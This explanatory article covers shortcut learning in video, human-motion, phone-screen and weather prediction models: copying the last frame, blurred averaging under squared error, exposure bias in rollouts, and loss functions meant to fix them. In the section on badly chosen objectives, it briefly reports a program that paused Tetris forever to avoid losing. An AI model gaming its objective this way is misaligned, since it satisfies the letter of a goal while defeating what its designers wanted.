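# Shortcut solutions in learned video and physics prediction models

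## What video and physics predictors are trained to do, and what counts as a shortcut

A prediction model, or predictor, takes a record of the recent past and forecasts what comes next. The record may be a few frames of video, the view from a car's front camera, or a table of physical quantities such as the positions of planets. The model is a neural network that starts with random internal settings. Training adjusts these settings over many recorded examples until the forecasts are close to what happened, without anyone programming in the rules of motion. A shortcut is a rule that forecasts well on recordings like the training examples but relies on a cue other than what causes the change, so it fails when that cue no longer accompanies the real cause.

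Some of these predictors are already in use. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a commercial model that generates video frame by frame, in real time, as a user steers it with camera movements or robot commands. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, present a simulator for two-armed robots that starts from a few real frames and then runs on its own from recorded arm movements. They warn users of the online demo that the cloth "will look strange" if they push the arms to places the training data doesn't cover. In the sciences, a network that reproduces the output of a physical simulation, or the recorded evolution of a physical system, is called an emulator.

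Many of these systems are also called "world models". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a narrow meaning, a model that can predict what would happen if an agent took certain actions, from a broad one that includes anything that generates future states. Here, a "predictor" is a model trained only to forecast observations, and a "world model" is one that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes, including under actions. A world model is faithful if its forecasts change as the real system's would when the state or the action changes, even in cases unlike the training data. Researchers disagree about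 whether training a model only to forecast observations must produce a world model.

### The hidden process and the visible score

Take a ball rolling across a table. Its state is the set of quantities that fix its future: position, velocity, and mass if it is going to hit something. Call the state at time t z(t). The dynamics are the rule F that turns one state into the next:

z(t+1) = F(z(t))

If someone can push the ball, the rule also takes the action a(t): z(t+1) = F(z(t), a(t)). A camera records only a frame, I(t) = R(z(t)), where rendering, R, turns the physical situation z(t) into a picture. The notation is adapted from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which trained video generators on simulated balls.

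The predictor receives the first few frames, I(1) to I(c), and outputs a forecast of the rest. A loss function then turns the gap between forecast and recording into a single number, and training lowers that number. Kang and colleagues write theirs as

−log p(I(c+1), …, I(L) | I(1), …, I(c))

which is small when the model gave high probability to the frames that actually followed. Every symbol inside the brackets is a frame. The true state and the true rule appear nowhere, so training puts pressure on them only indirectly, through whatever difference they make to the pictures. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Frames the Future*, make the same point about memory in video generators: two internal states can yield the same immediate output and still differ a great deal in what they preserve for later.

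Frames also carry less information than states. A single frame shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so two balls with quite different futures can look identical. Kang and colleagues supplied three frames in their ball experiments, which is enough to work out the velocity. Because video omits information about the state, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, call it a partial and lossy trace of a hidden world. Predictors of physical quantities face a milder version of this problem. A data set may list the planets' positions directly but omit their masses. As with video, the loss compares predictions with recorded data and does not check whether the model has learned the true rule.

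*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict the next observation from the history and the current action from models that use only the history. Ordinary video has no action labels, so most available footage suits history-only models. The drawback is that these models implicitly average over whatever the people or robots in their training data tended to do.

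The commonest loss for a single forecast is squared error. For a real frame f and a forecast g with n pixel values each, it is

(1/n) Σ (f_i − g_i)²

that is, the average of the squared differences, pixel by pixel. The formula gives every pixel the same weight, whatever it depicts. A frame of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 of them. If the ball covers 100 and the forecast puts it in entirely the wrong place, at most 200 pixels are wrong: the 100 where the ball should be and the 100 where it should not. The other 98.8 per cent of the picture can be perfect, which is why simply copying the last frame can score well. And where several futures are possible, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which on a screen looks like blur.

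### True histories, rollouts and diffusion

To forecast more than one step ahead, a model repeatedly feeds its own output back in as input, producing a rollout. Training usually works differently. In teacher forcing, which *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) describes, the model predicts each frame from the true frames before it, so a mistake at one step never reaches the next. If a model always draws a ball one pixel to the right of where its input implies, the error stays at one pixel when the model is given true frames, but grows to thirty pixels over a thirty-frame rollout. By then the model may be working from frames unlike any in its training data.

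This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains why it is hard to train away. Once the model's ball has drifted, no recording exists of what should follow the drifted frame, so the usual loss has nothing to compare the model's next frame with. Self Forcing avoids this problem by training on the model's own rollouts with a loss that needs no matching recording, but errors still accumulate severely in videos longer than those used in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that teacher forcing remains the standard training stage for video generators that work step by step, and that colour shifts and blurring appear even in models without the mismatch. Yu and colleagues report that many models look strong on one-step forecasts from true histories but degrade sharply in long rollouts, so a good score on the first kind of test is weak evidence of how a model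 will do on the second.

Most current video generators are diffusion models. An encoder network compresses the video into a much smaller array of numbers, u. Training adds varying amounts of random noise ε to u, and the diffusion network is trained to estimate that noise. The loss is again squared error, which Wu and colleagues write as the average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖², where ε̂ is the network's estimate. To produce a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the opening frames or a text prompt, and a decoder turns the resulting array into frames. Different starting noise gives different videos, so the model can show one possible future, whereas a plain squared-error forecast would show the average of them all. Like the physical state z, u is compact and hidden from view, but the encoder only has to let the decoder redraw the frames, which doesn't require a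 number for the ball's velocity or mass. Wu and colleagues therefore class prediction of such arrays with prediction of frames.

Good-looking output is weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, meaning that neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, meaning that some possible course of events could have produced the whole video. If a room's layout changes while the camera is pointed elsewhere, the video is temporally coherent throughout but not world-consistent. A film cut breaks temporal coherence without breaking world consistency.

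### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location.

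At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures can't distinguish these rules, and neither could the network, because nothing in its data marked shape as the intended cue. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on new examples from the same range as the training data (in-distribution) and fails on examples from outside it (out-of-distribution), whereas an overfitted model does well on its training examples but already fails on new ones of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues add that enlarging a data set rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts, because a larger collection usually contains the same coincidences.

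For images, they concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". It is easier to define for physical prediction, at least where a simulator or a known law gives the correct answer for any starting state.

Whether a model uses a shortcut depends on how hard the real cause is to detect, as well as on coincidences in the training data. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) reports a test with handwritten digits that drift across the screen in one of eight directions. The direction alone determined the right answer, but in training the digits' tint was also correlated with it. When the digits travelled far and the picture was clean, an ordinary model used the motion and scored 100 per cent on out-of-distribution clips. With a shorter path and added noise, the same kind of model used colour instead and scored 21 per cent, where guessing would give 12.5. A version trained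 with a counterfactual objective stayed above 99 per cent.

### Inaccuracy and badly chosen objectives

Plain inaccuracy is often called a shortcut too, but it is a different fault. A model may be learning the right rule but lack the data, size or training time to apply it precisely. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, a small model trained on 30,000 videos of a ball in steady motion had an average velocity error of 0.022 on familiar cases. A model about fourteen times larger, trained on 3 million videos, reduced the error to 0.012, and the measuring procedure alone accounts for 0.010. Errors that shrink like this call for more training. A large error outside the training range does not by itself prove a shortcut, since a model that has learned an approximation of the right rule can also get worse there. Stronger evidence is an error that follows the cue, such as a forecast that changes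 when the colour is changed but the motion is not.

The remaining fault is a poor choice of loss. Zhu gives an extreme case. Some predictors forecast a learned summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself, and the network that writes the summaries trains alongside the one that predicts them. If the summary is the same constant for every input, prediction is perfect but the summary is useless. This is not a shortcut in the sense above, because the loss would not rise on any new test set. The blurred average is a less extreme example of the same fault. Yu and colleagues discuss a broader version, called objective mismatch, which they trace to research on agents that plan with learned models. In that research, accuracy at predicting one step ahead often has no correlation with how well the agent then performs.

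Geirhos and colleagues do not distinguish shortcuts from bad objectives. They count as a shortcut a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, even though pausing satisfied the goal its designers had set. The distinction matters for predictors because the two problems need different repairs. A shortcut calls for data or training in which it no longer coincides with the intended solution. A bad objective needs a new loss, and more data will not help. A single model can have both problems and also be inaccurate, so the problems can be hard to tell apart.

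### Three standards for a faithful model

The following sections use three standards to judge cases. The most lenient is accuracy on new examples drawn from the same range as the training set, which is what most published scores measure. A model that fails this standard is of little use as a forecaster, but one that passes may have learned the right rule or any number of shortcuts.

Under a stricter standard, a model must also make accurate forecasts outside the range of its training data. Kang and colleagues tested this with balls larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training. They also tested an intermediate case, with new combinations of familiar objects. The argument for this standard is that a law such as the conservation of momentum also holds outside the training data. One objection is that no learned approximation is accurate everywhere, and a model may still work well enough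 in the conditions its users meet. How far outside the training range a test goes therefore matters as much as the model's score.

The third standard is a correct response to changed causes. Yu and colleagues distinguish P(future | history) from P(future | history, do(action)), where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside instead of observing what the usual driver or robot chose. Giving the model an action as input does not guarantee that it predicts the second quantity. For example, people in driving logs may brake mainly because they have seen a hazard that the camera missed. A model that learned to associate braking with danger from those logs may forecast a hazard whenever a user presses the brake on an empty road. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that observing an action and setting it are equivalent only if the logged action carries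 no information about the world beyond what the history already contains. The logs must also include enough variety. If no driver ever steered towards the kerb, a model cannot learn from them what happens next.

A strict counterfactual requires still more. Suppose a recorded car kept its speed and a cyclist swerved into its path. To predict what would have happened in that same episode if the car had braked, a model should use the later evidence that the cyclist was about to swerve. A forecast from the earlier history alone would also have to allow for the cyclist riding straight on. Most tests of predictors only change one cause, such as a steering command or the mass of a ball, and check whether the forecast changes as the real outcome would. In the cases below, "counterfactual test" has this looser meaning.

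## Copying the last frame

The simplest shortcut for a video predictor is to repeat the last frame it received. Forecasters call this rule persistence and use it as a baseline that a useful model should beat. It is often hard to beat, even though it contains no dynamics.

Suppose a white square of 4 by 4 pixels sits on a black frame of 64 by 64, and in the next frame it moves one pixel left or right. A copy of the last frame gets 8 pixels wrong: the 4 that the square has just left and the 4 that it has just entered. A forecast that moves the square the right way gets none wrong. One that moves it the wrong way puts it two pixels from its true position and gets 16 wrong. A model that picks the right direction with probability p therefore gets 16(1 − p) pixels wrong on average, which is less than 8 only if p is more than one half. With no clue to the direction, committing to one gains nothing.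 (Under squared error, a blurred average of the two futures would beat both options.)

Copying has an even bigger advantage when the square often stays still. Suppose a model must predict 24 frames, and the square moves in only 4 of them, always to the right and at unpredictable times. Copying gets 8 pixels wrong on each of those 4 frames, or 32 in total. A model that has learned the direction and moves the square right every time gets those 4 frames exactly right, but it gets 8 pixels wrong on each of the other 20, for a total of 160, five times as many as copying.

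Raw scores hide all of this. Copying gets 8 of 4,096 pixels wrong, so it is 99.8 per cent correct, and a model that picks the right direction three times in four is 99.9 per cent correct. A skill score makes the difference visible by dividing the model's error by the error of copying on the same test clips:

S = 1 − E(model) / E(copy)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a copy of the last frame scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The model that is right three times in four scores 0.5.

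### PredNet and its review

*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) introduced PredNet, a video predictor based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes only the errors up to higher levels. Each layer of PredNet keeps a memory of what came before and uses it to forecast its own next input. The layer then subtracts the forecast from the actual input, and the difference becomes the input to the layer above. This difference also updates the layer's memory, together with a signal from the layer above. The bottom layer's input is the video itself, so its forecast is the predicted frame. Training reduces the differences, and the version that forecast best counted only those in the bottom layer, which amounts to minimizing the average absolute error of the pixels.

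Lotter and colleagues argued that accurate prediction of frames requires at least an implicit model of the objects in a scene and how they can move. On computer-drawn faces rotating at constant speed, PredNet's squared error was 0.0152, against 0.125 for copying the last frame, a skill of 0.88. They then trained PredNet on video from the roof of a car in Germany and tested it on dashboard video from Los Angeles, where its error was 0.00313, against 0.00795 for copying, a skill of 0.61. A linear readout of the network's internal activity, fitted to 1,000 labelled examples of mostly highway driving, explained 74 per cent of the variation in the car's steering angle, which is hard to explain if the network only copies. But when Lotter and colleagues shuffled the order of the frames in a clip, PredNet produced blurry pictures that mostly resembled the previous frame.

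In *Video Action Classification Using Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, Rane, Saxena and Szügyi (2019) trained PredNet on crowd-sourced clips of people doing things like putting an object on a table. These clips have long still stretches, whereas rotating faces and footage from a moving car change in almost every frame. They report that their best model copies the last frame if the previous two show no motion, shifts an object onward in the same direction if it is moving smoothly, and blurs the region around the object if the motion is hard to predict. They call the network reactive rather than predictive, since it responds to movement only after the movement has begun. Copying is statistically the better strategy on clips with so many still frames, they point out.

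Lowering the frame rate was meant to discourage copying by creating larger jumps between frames, which would force riskier forecasts. It didn't work. If 20 of 24 frames are static at 12 frames per second, then 5 of 6 are static at 3 frames per second, so copying the last frame is correct just as often. The remaining motion is also more abrupt, with objects appearing suddenly. Of the rates tested (3, 6 and 12 frames per second), the highest gave the most useful forecasts.

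During rollouts, the model went back to copying even after motion had started. In one clip of a rotating computer chip, the rotation continued faintly for two steps after the model began predicting from its own output, and then the forecast froze. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the same reactive behavior, in which a forecast with slightly too little motion becomes the next input and the model responds as if the action had stopped. They do not consider the result conclusive, because a different training procedure might have helped. Lotter and colleagues had trained a version of PredNet on its own forecasts, and its error on car footage stayed well below that of copying the last real frame.

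### How frame rate and background inflate scores

Frame rate can still distort an evaluation, even though the experiment with frame rates failed. Suppose the white square moves steadily at 12 pixels per second. At 3 frames per second, it moves 4 pixels between frames, clear of its old position, and copying the last frame gets 32 pixels wrong. At 12 frames per second, it moves 1 pixel and copying gets 8 wrong. Recording four times as often cuts the copying error to a quarter, though the motion is identical. Two models tested at different frame rates therefore can't be compared on raw error. A skill score at least adjusts for how easy copying was in each test.

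Static background has a similar effect. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports scores for a robot video model as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic form of squared error in which 10 decibels more means an error ten times smaller. The same forecasts scored 20.49 decibels over the whole frame and 16.86 over the region of interest, which a motion mask selects. The gap corresponds to a squared error roughly 2.3 times as large in that region as over the whole frame.

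*ACWM-Phys* (2026) proposes a weighted squared error to discourage copying. Each pixel's weight is 0.01 + m, where m is the pixel's largest change from the first frame at any time in the real video. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 8 pixels that change when the square moves get a weight of 1.01 and the rest get 0.01, so an error on the moving edge counts about a hundred times as much as the same error in the still background. The weights come only from the real video, however, so a model that adds movement there receives almost no penalty.

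Rane and colleagues used a measure that penalizes copying. It multiplies the forecast's similarity to the true next frame by its dissimilarity to the previous one, so an exact copy scores zero, but so does a correct forecast of a still scene. Skill relative to persistence avoids this problem, but small errors in how a model redraws thousands of unchanged background pixels can still outweigh its success with the moving part. It is probably fairest to compute the skill score on the moving region and report the background separately.

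### Human motion: networks that lost to a frozen pose

A baseline that copies the last frame can also reveal poor predictions by models that don't copy. In *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks*, Martinez, Black and Romero (2017) examined networks that forecast a person's movements from recordings of the joints. They added a zero-velocity baseline, missing from earlier work with such networks, which assumes the person holds the last observed pose. This baseline beat three leading systems, ERD, LSTM-3LR and SRNN, on walking, eating, smoking and discussion, at every interval from 80 to 400 milliseconds. *Predicting Long-Term Skeletal Motions by a Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Recurrent Network* (2019) reported the same ranking.

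The networks' main fault was a jump between the last real pose and the first predicted one. They did not represent the starting pose precisely enough to continue from it. Adding noise during training to stabilize long rollouts made the jump worse. Instead of adding noise, Martinez and colleagues fed the network its own forecasts during training. They also made it output a change in pose, which they added to the previous pose. An output of zero repeats the previous pose exactly, so the network only has to learn departures from it. This design, called a residual connection, builds the persistence baseline into the model.

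The table shows that the repair worked for some activities and not others. It includes the later systems *PVRED* (2019), which also uses velocities, and *KOALA* (2026), which forecasts poses from how a person's body disturbs WiFi signals. Errors are in joint-angle units, except KOALA's, which are in millimetres.

| Model and test | Time ahead | Model's error | Frozen pose | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
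| SRNN, walking | 0.4 s | 1.30 | 1.15 | −0.13 |
| SRNN, discussion | 0.4 s | 1.93 | 1.04 | −0.86 |
| Residual network, walking | 0.4 s | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Residual network, discussion | 0.4 s | 1.09 | 1.04 | −0.05 |
| *PVRED*, walking | 1 s | 0.53 | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| *PVRED*, jumping | 1 s | 1.75 | 1.77 | 0.01 |
| *KOALA*, all motion | 0.1 s | 52.1 | 56.3 | 0.07 |
| *KOALA*, all motion | 2 s | 61.9 | 78.9 | 0.22 |

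Walking is repetitive, so past frames reveal a lot about the next step. People's gestures in conversation are much less regular, and on those the residual network did slightly worse than copying the last frame. Over a tenth of a second, the body hardly moves, so even a good model has little room to improve on copying. Averaging results across activities and time intervals would hide both effects.

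### Phone screens and still images

Copying the last frame can be especially inaccurate for phone screens, because one tap can replace the whole picture. Some programs that operate a phone for its user use a predictor to preview the result of each possible action. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, found that such predictors can return something close to the current screen even when the real screen changes completely. They call this the identity shortcut.

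To measure identity shortcuts, they shrank each screenshot to 64 by 64 grey pixels and compared pairs by their average absolute pixel difference. A forecast counts as a shortcut if its difference from the current screen is below 0.08 and also smaller than the difference between the current screen and the real next one. They sorted 2,500 recorded steps by how much the screen really changed (less than 0.08, from 0.08 to 0.24, or more than 0.24). For both predictors they tested, larger real changes came with a higher share of shortcuts, and the phone-operating program chose the right action less often.

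The measure is most convincing for large changes, because when the real change is below 0.08, a nearly perfect forecast that changes slightly too little also counts as a shortcut. The two predictors failed in different ways. One, a diffusion model, reproduced the current screen with small changes in texture even when the real next screen belonged to another app. The other, Code2World, writes the next screen as web-page code and rarely copied the current one exactly. When it failed, it typically produced a plausible page that the action would not have led to instead of a copy.

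To fix this, Yu, Choi and colleagues trained a model to predict a compact numerical summary of the next screen instead of its pixels. A contrastive loss trains the prediction to be close to the summary of the real next screen and far from summaries of the current screen and other recorded screens. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks, one program's success rate rose from 27.7 to 40.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from training the model to rank the possible actions, which alone brought the rate to 36.4 per cent. Adding next-screen prediction trained by ordinary matching raised it to 38.2, and the contrastive loss added the last two points, or two to three tasks in a single run. The measured share of shortcuts also fell, but the comparison is loose because the new model predicts summaries while the others predict pixels.

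Video generators that start from a photograph have a milder version of the same fault and produce too little motion. *Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the early steps of generation, when the video is still mostly noise and the model relies too heavily on the clean photograph. *FlashI2V* (2025) describes the problem as a shortcut and as still unsolved.

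*Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) tests whether reliance on the first frame causes the lack of motion. Video generators contain an attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the video draws on every other part. Motion increased when the researchers weakened the link from later frames to the first one during the early steps of generation, and the videos became more static when they strengthened it. Weakening the link raised a benchmark score for the amount of motion from 51.7 to 64.8 in the generator Wan 2.2 and from 30.9 to 52.9 in CogVideoX-5B, while picture quality fell by less than one point. This is good evidence that excessive reliance on the first frame suppresses motion. The score counts any movement, however, so it doesn't show whether the added motion is physically correct.

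### When copying is the right forecast

Copying the last frame is a failure only when the earlier frames contain a cue that something is about to change, such as an arm already tensed to reach. If a hand rests beside a cup and nothing shows when it will move, repeating the frame is the best single forecast for almost every moment of the clip. Some of the copying that Rane and colleagues reported in their review of PredNet was probably of this second kind, but they did not separate the two.

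A tap on a phone is a clearer case, because the action is part of the input and often determines what comes next. The rotating chip is another, since PredNet had already captured its motion before losing it. Where there is no such argument, another model's score can show that better prediction was possible. On video of people moving, Lotter and colleagues list 32.0 decibels for copying, 38.9 for PredNet and 42.1 for a competing model, so the frames must have held enough information to beat copying by a wide margin. An older type of network in the same comparison scored 26.7, with more than three times the squared error of copying.

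Beating persistence is still weak evidence that a model has learned dynamics. A model can do it by continuing the motion in its input, as PredNet did with smoothly moving objects and as a driving model can do with the car's past motion. For footage in steady motion, a better baseline is constant velocity, which shifts each object by the same amount as in the last step. It predicts a rolling ball's path almost perfectly until the ball reaches a wall, where it wrongly predicts that the ball will pass through.

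## Blurred forecasts from averaging over possible futures

When the input frames don't show which way an object will move, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blend of the possible futures. To see why, let Y be the brightness that one pixel will have, g the forecast, and m the average of Y over all the futures that could follow the input frames, weighted by their probability. Then

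E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − g)²

where E stands for the expected value. (Multiplying out the left side also gives a cross term, 2(m − g)(Y − m), but Y − m averages to zero.) The first term on the right is the pixel's variance, which no forecast can reduce. The second is zero only if g = m. The best forecast is therefore m, which statisticians call the conditional mean. The squared error of a frame is a sum over its pixels, so the best frame has the conditional mean at every pixel.

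Suppose a bright pixel, with value 1, will appear on a black background at one of two places with equal chance. Predicting half brightness at both places gives a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, wherever the pixel appears. Committing to one place gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. An entirely black frame also gives an error of 1. With ten equally likely places, predicting the mean, a brightness of 0.1 at each place, gives an error of 0.9, compared with 1 for a black frame and an average of 1.8 for committing to one place. The forecast with the lowest average error therefore gets fainter as the number of possible places grows. When an object is many pixels wide and its possible positions overlap, the same averaging produces a smear.

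### Early repairs in video

In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) traced blur in video forecasts to averaging over possible futures. They trained networks to predict the next frame from the previous four and tried several ways of sharpening the predictions.

One way to reduce blur was to train with absolute error, which makes the best forecast for each pixel the median of its possible values instead of the mean. This removes the faint copies of an object that averaging produces, but it can also remove the object itself. If a bright object is equally likely to appear in any of ten separate places on a black background, each pixel is dark at least nine times in ten, so the best forecast is a black frame. Another way was to add a gradient difference loss, which compares the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels in the forecast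 with those in the real frame. This adds a penalty for smearing an edge over several pixels.

The third was adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, receives the input frames followed by either the real next frame or the forecast, and learns to distinguish the two. The predictor learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real. A blend of two futures is easy to detect because no real frame looks like it. Mathieu and colleagues combined the adversarial loss with squared error because the adversarial loss alone can make training unstable.

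They scored the moving parts of 378 test videos by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. An asterisk marks models that had extra training on larger patches of video.

| Training loss or baseline | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one resolution | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Squared error, several resolutions | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 |
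| Absolute error and gradient difference | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Absolute error and gradient difference* | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| Adversarial* | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial and gradient difference* | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Copy of the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Optical flow | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The networks trained on squared error alone did worse than copying and had the lowest scores in the table. Averaging alone is unlikely to explain this, because the score is itself a form of squared error, and a true conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast. The optical-flow baseline, which carries pixels onward along their recent paths, did much better. Much of the next frame was evidently predictable, so some of the blur probably came from motion that the networks had failed to learn. The best model beat optical flow only after further training on videos from the test collection, which raised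 its scores to 32.0 and 28.9. In a harder task, smaller networks predicted eight frames at once, and all of them did worse than copying, even on the eighth frame.

### The double penalty for a misplaced storm

Weather forecasting poses the same problem, with maps of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in place of frames. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained a network on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. The network takes two maps six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats this to forecast ten days ahead. Its loss is squared error, averaged over rollouts of up to three days by the end of training.

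Meteorologists measure blur by splitting a map into waves of different lengths and computing the power, or squared amplitude, at each length. GraphCast's forecasts had too little power at short and medium wavelengths, and the shortfall grew with lead time. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), cloud forecasts from models trained on squared error were smoother at three hours than at one, mostly at scales below 100 km, while the power spectrum of MPAS, a physics-based model, hardly changed.

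The reason is what forecasters call the double penalty. Suppose a storm covers n grid cells and raises some quantity by 1 in each. A forecast that puts the storm entirely in the wrong place is off by 1 in 2n cells, the n where the storm occurred and the n where it was predicted. A forecast with no storm is off by 1 in only n cells.

Small features suffer most. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) considers a wave of amplitude A that repeats ℓ times around the globe. If the forecast shifts it by an angle Δθ, the mean squared error is

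A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)]

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of A²/2, so predicting it at full strength reduces the error only if the wave is misplaced by less than a sixth of a wavelength. That limit is about 1,300 km for a planetary wave with ℓ = 5, which is about 8,000 km long, and 33 km for a thunderstorm system with ℓ = 200. Misplacing the planetary wave by 50 km barely affects the score, but misplacing the thunderstorm system by the same distance gives twice the error of leaving it out.

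Under squared error, the best choice is usually a weakened feature, somewhere between full strength and nothing. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how weak it should be. Let ρ be the correlation between forecast and reality, and σ the forecast's variability as a fraction of reality's. The expected squared error is then proportional to

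σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has half the real variability and an error of 0.75, while a full-strength forecast and a flat one both score 1. In a coarser version of GraphCast, Subich and colleagues compared the two quantities during training for waves about 400 km long. The forecast's amplitude tracked its correlation with reality closely: the network smoothed these waves early on, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them.

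Physics-based forecasts don't blur in this way, so a comparison by squared error might favour GraphCast unfairly. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets. When Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by the amount that minimized its error, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0 per cent. They also found that longer training rollouts made GraphCast's forecasts blurrier. But a model trained on short rollouts and blurred afterwards had larger errors than one trained on long rollouts, so the long rollouts evidently did more than add blur. For another weather network, *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that lengthening the rollouts beyond seven steps added blur without reducing the error.

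### A loss that keeps fine detail

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that weakening a feature no longer pays. At a given wavelength, let a be the amplitude of the forecast, b the real amplitude and c their coherence, which measures how well the waves line up. Ordinary squared error is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term penalizes the wrong strength and the second the wrong position. But the second term contains a, so a model that can't place a feature can reduce the penalty by making the feature fainter. The modified loss is

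(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

The position penalty now stays at 2b²(1 − c) no matter how faint the forecast becomes, and the best amplitude is the real one, a = b.

They used this loss to train an already trained GraphCast further. Before this, its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real power at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. Afterwards, they stayed sharp down to about 160 km, below which they had too much power. The comparison is inexact because the first figure marks where smoothing sets in and the second where noise does. The same further training with ordinary squared error or absolute error left the forecasts too smooth, so the sharpening came from the new loss. *FastNet* (2025) reports that a modified spectral loss in a different model reduced smoothing and slowed its growth with lead time.

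Five days ahead, the old and new versions both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the old version made it unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the new version removed most of the old one's tendency to forecast tropical cyclones as too weak, without changing the average position error.

Sharper maps could still contain meaningless noise. To check, Subich and colleagues grouped forecasts that started at different times but were valid for the same moment, and scored each group as a set of possible outcomes. At seven and a half days ahead, the error for the pressure pattern in the middle atmosphere fell from 162.5 to 153.3. Further training with plain squared error lowered it to 155.7, so only about a quarter of the gain came from the new loss. Rain forecasts got worse at short lead times.

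### Sampling one future at a time

Generative models avoid averaging over possible futures by producing one per run. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate 15-day weather forecasts in 12-hour steps. Runs from different starting noise form an ensemble that shows the range of possible outcomes, and averaging them still gives the smooth mean. GenCast was more accurate than ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets.

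Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, replaced diffusion with a faster method, FGN. Their network receives 32 random numbers and produces a sharp global map in one pass. In training, it makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and compares them with the real value y at each place:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part of the score rewards accuracy, and the second rewards disagreement between the forecasts. For the bright pixel with two possible places, two identical half-bright forecasts receive a total penalty of 1. Two independent forecasts that each commit to a place at random receive an average penalty of 0.5. This score, a form of the continuous ranked probability score, favours sampling over the blending that squared error favours. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9 per cent of targets, by 6.5 per cent on average, and kept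 its fine-scale power out to 15 days.

Its current successor, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), issues 64 forecasts every hour. It improved on the previous version by roughly 5 per cent for variables above the surface, equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time.

### Whether blur is a shortcut

A conditional mean differs from a shortcut because it doesn't rely on a false cue. To predict half brightness at exactly two places, a model must have learned that the pixel can appear only there. Even a model that had learned the dynamics perfectly would blur under squared error if its input left the state uncertain. The cyclone results fit this view, since the new loss made the storms stronger without changing how well the model placed them. This kind of blur comes from a badly chosen objective, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

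Blur can also result from poor learning, because a model that has learned little about the motion faces more uncertainty than the input requires. The blurred frames alone don't show whether the uncertainty comes from the input or from the model. If another forecaster does better from the same input, as optical flow did for Mathieu and colleagues, then the model's poor learning contributed to the blur.

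The mean can be the best forecast under squared error and still may not be a possible state of the world. In the example, exactly one pixel is always bright, but the mean forecast shows two half-bright pixels. Similarly, suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 40 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. The mean forecast is 20 metres per second for each town, so a system that issues warnings above 30 would warn neither, although one of them is certain to exceed that threshold.

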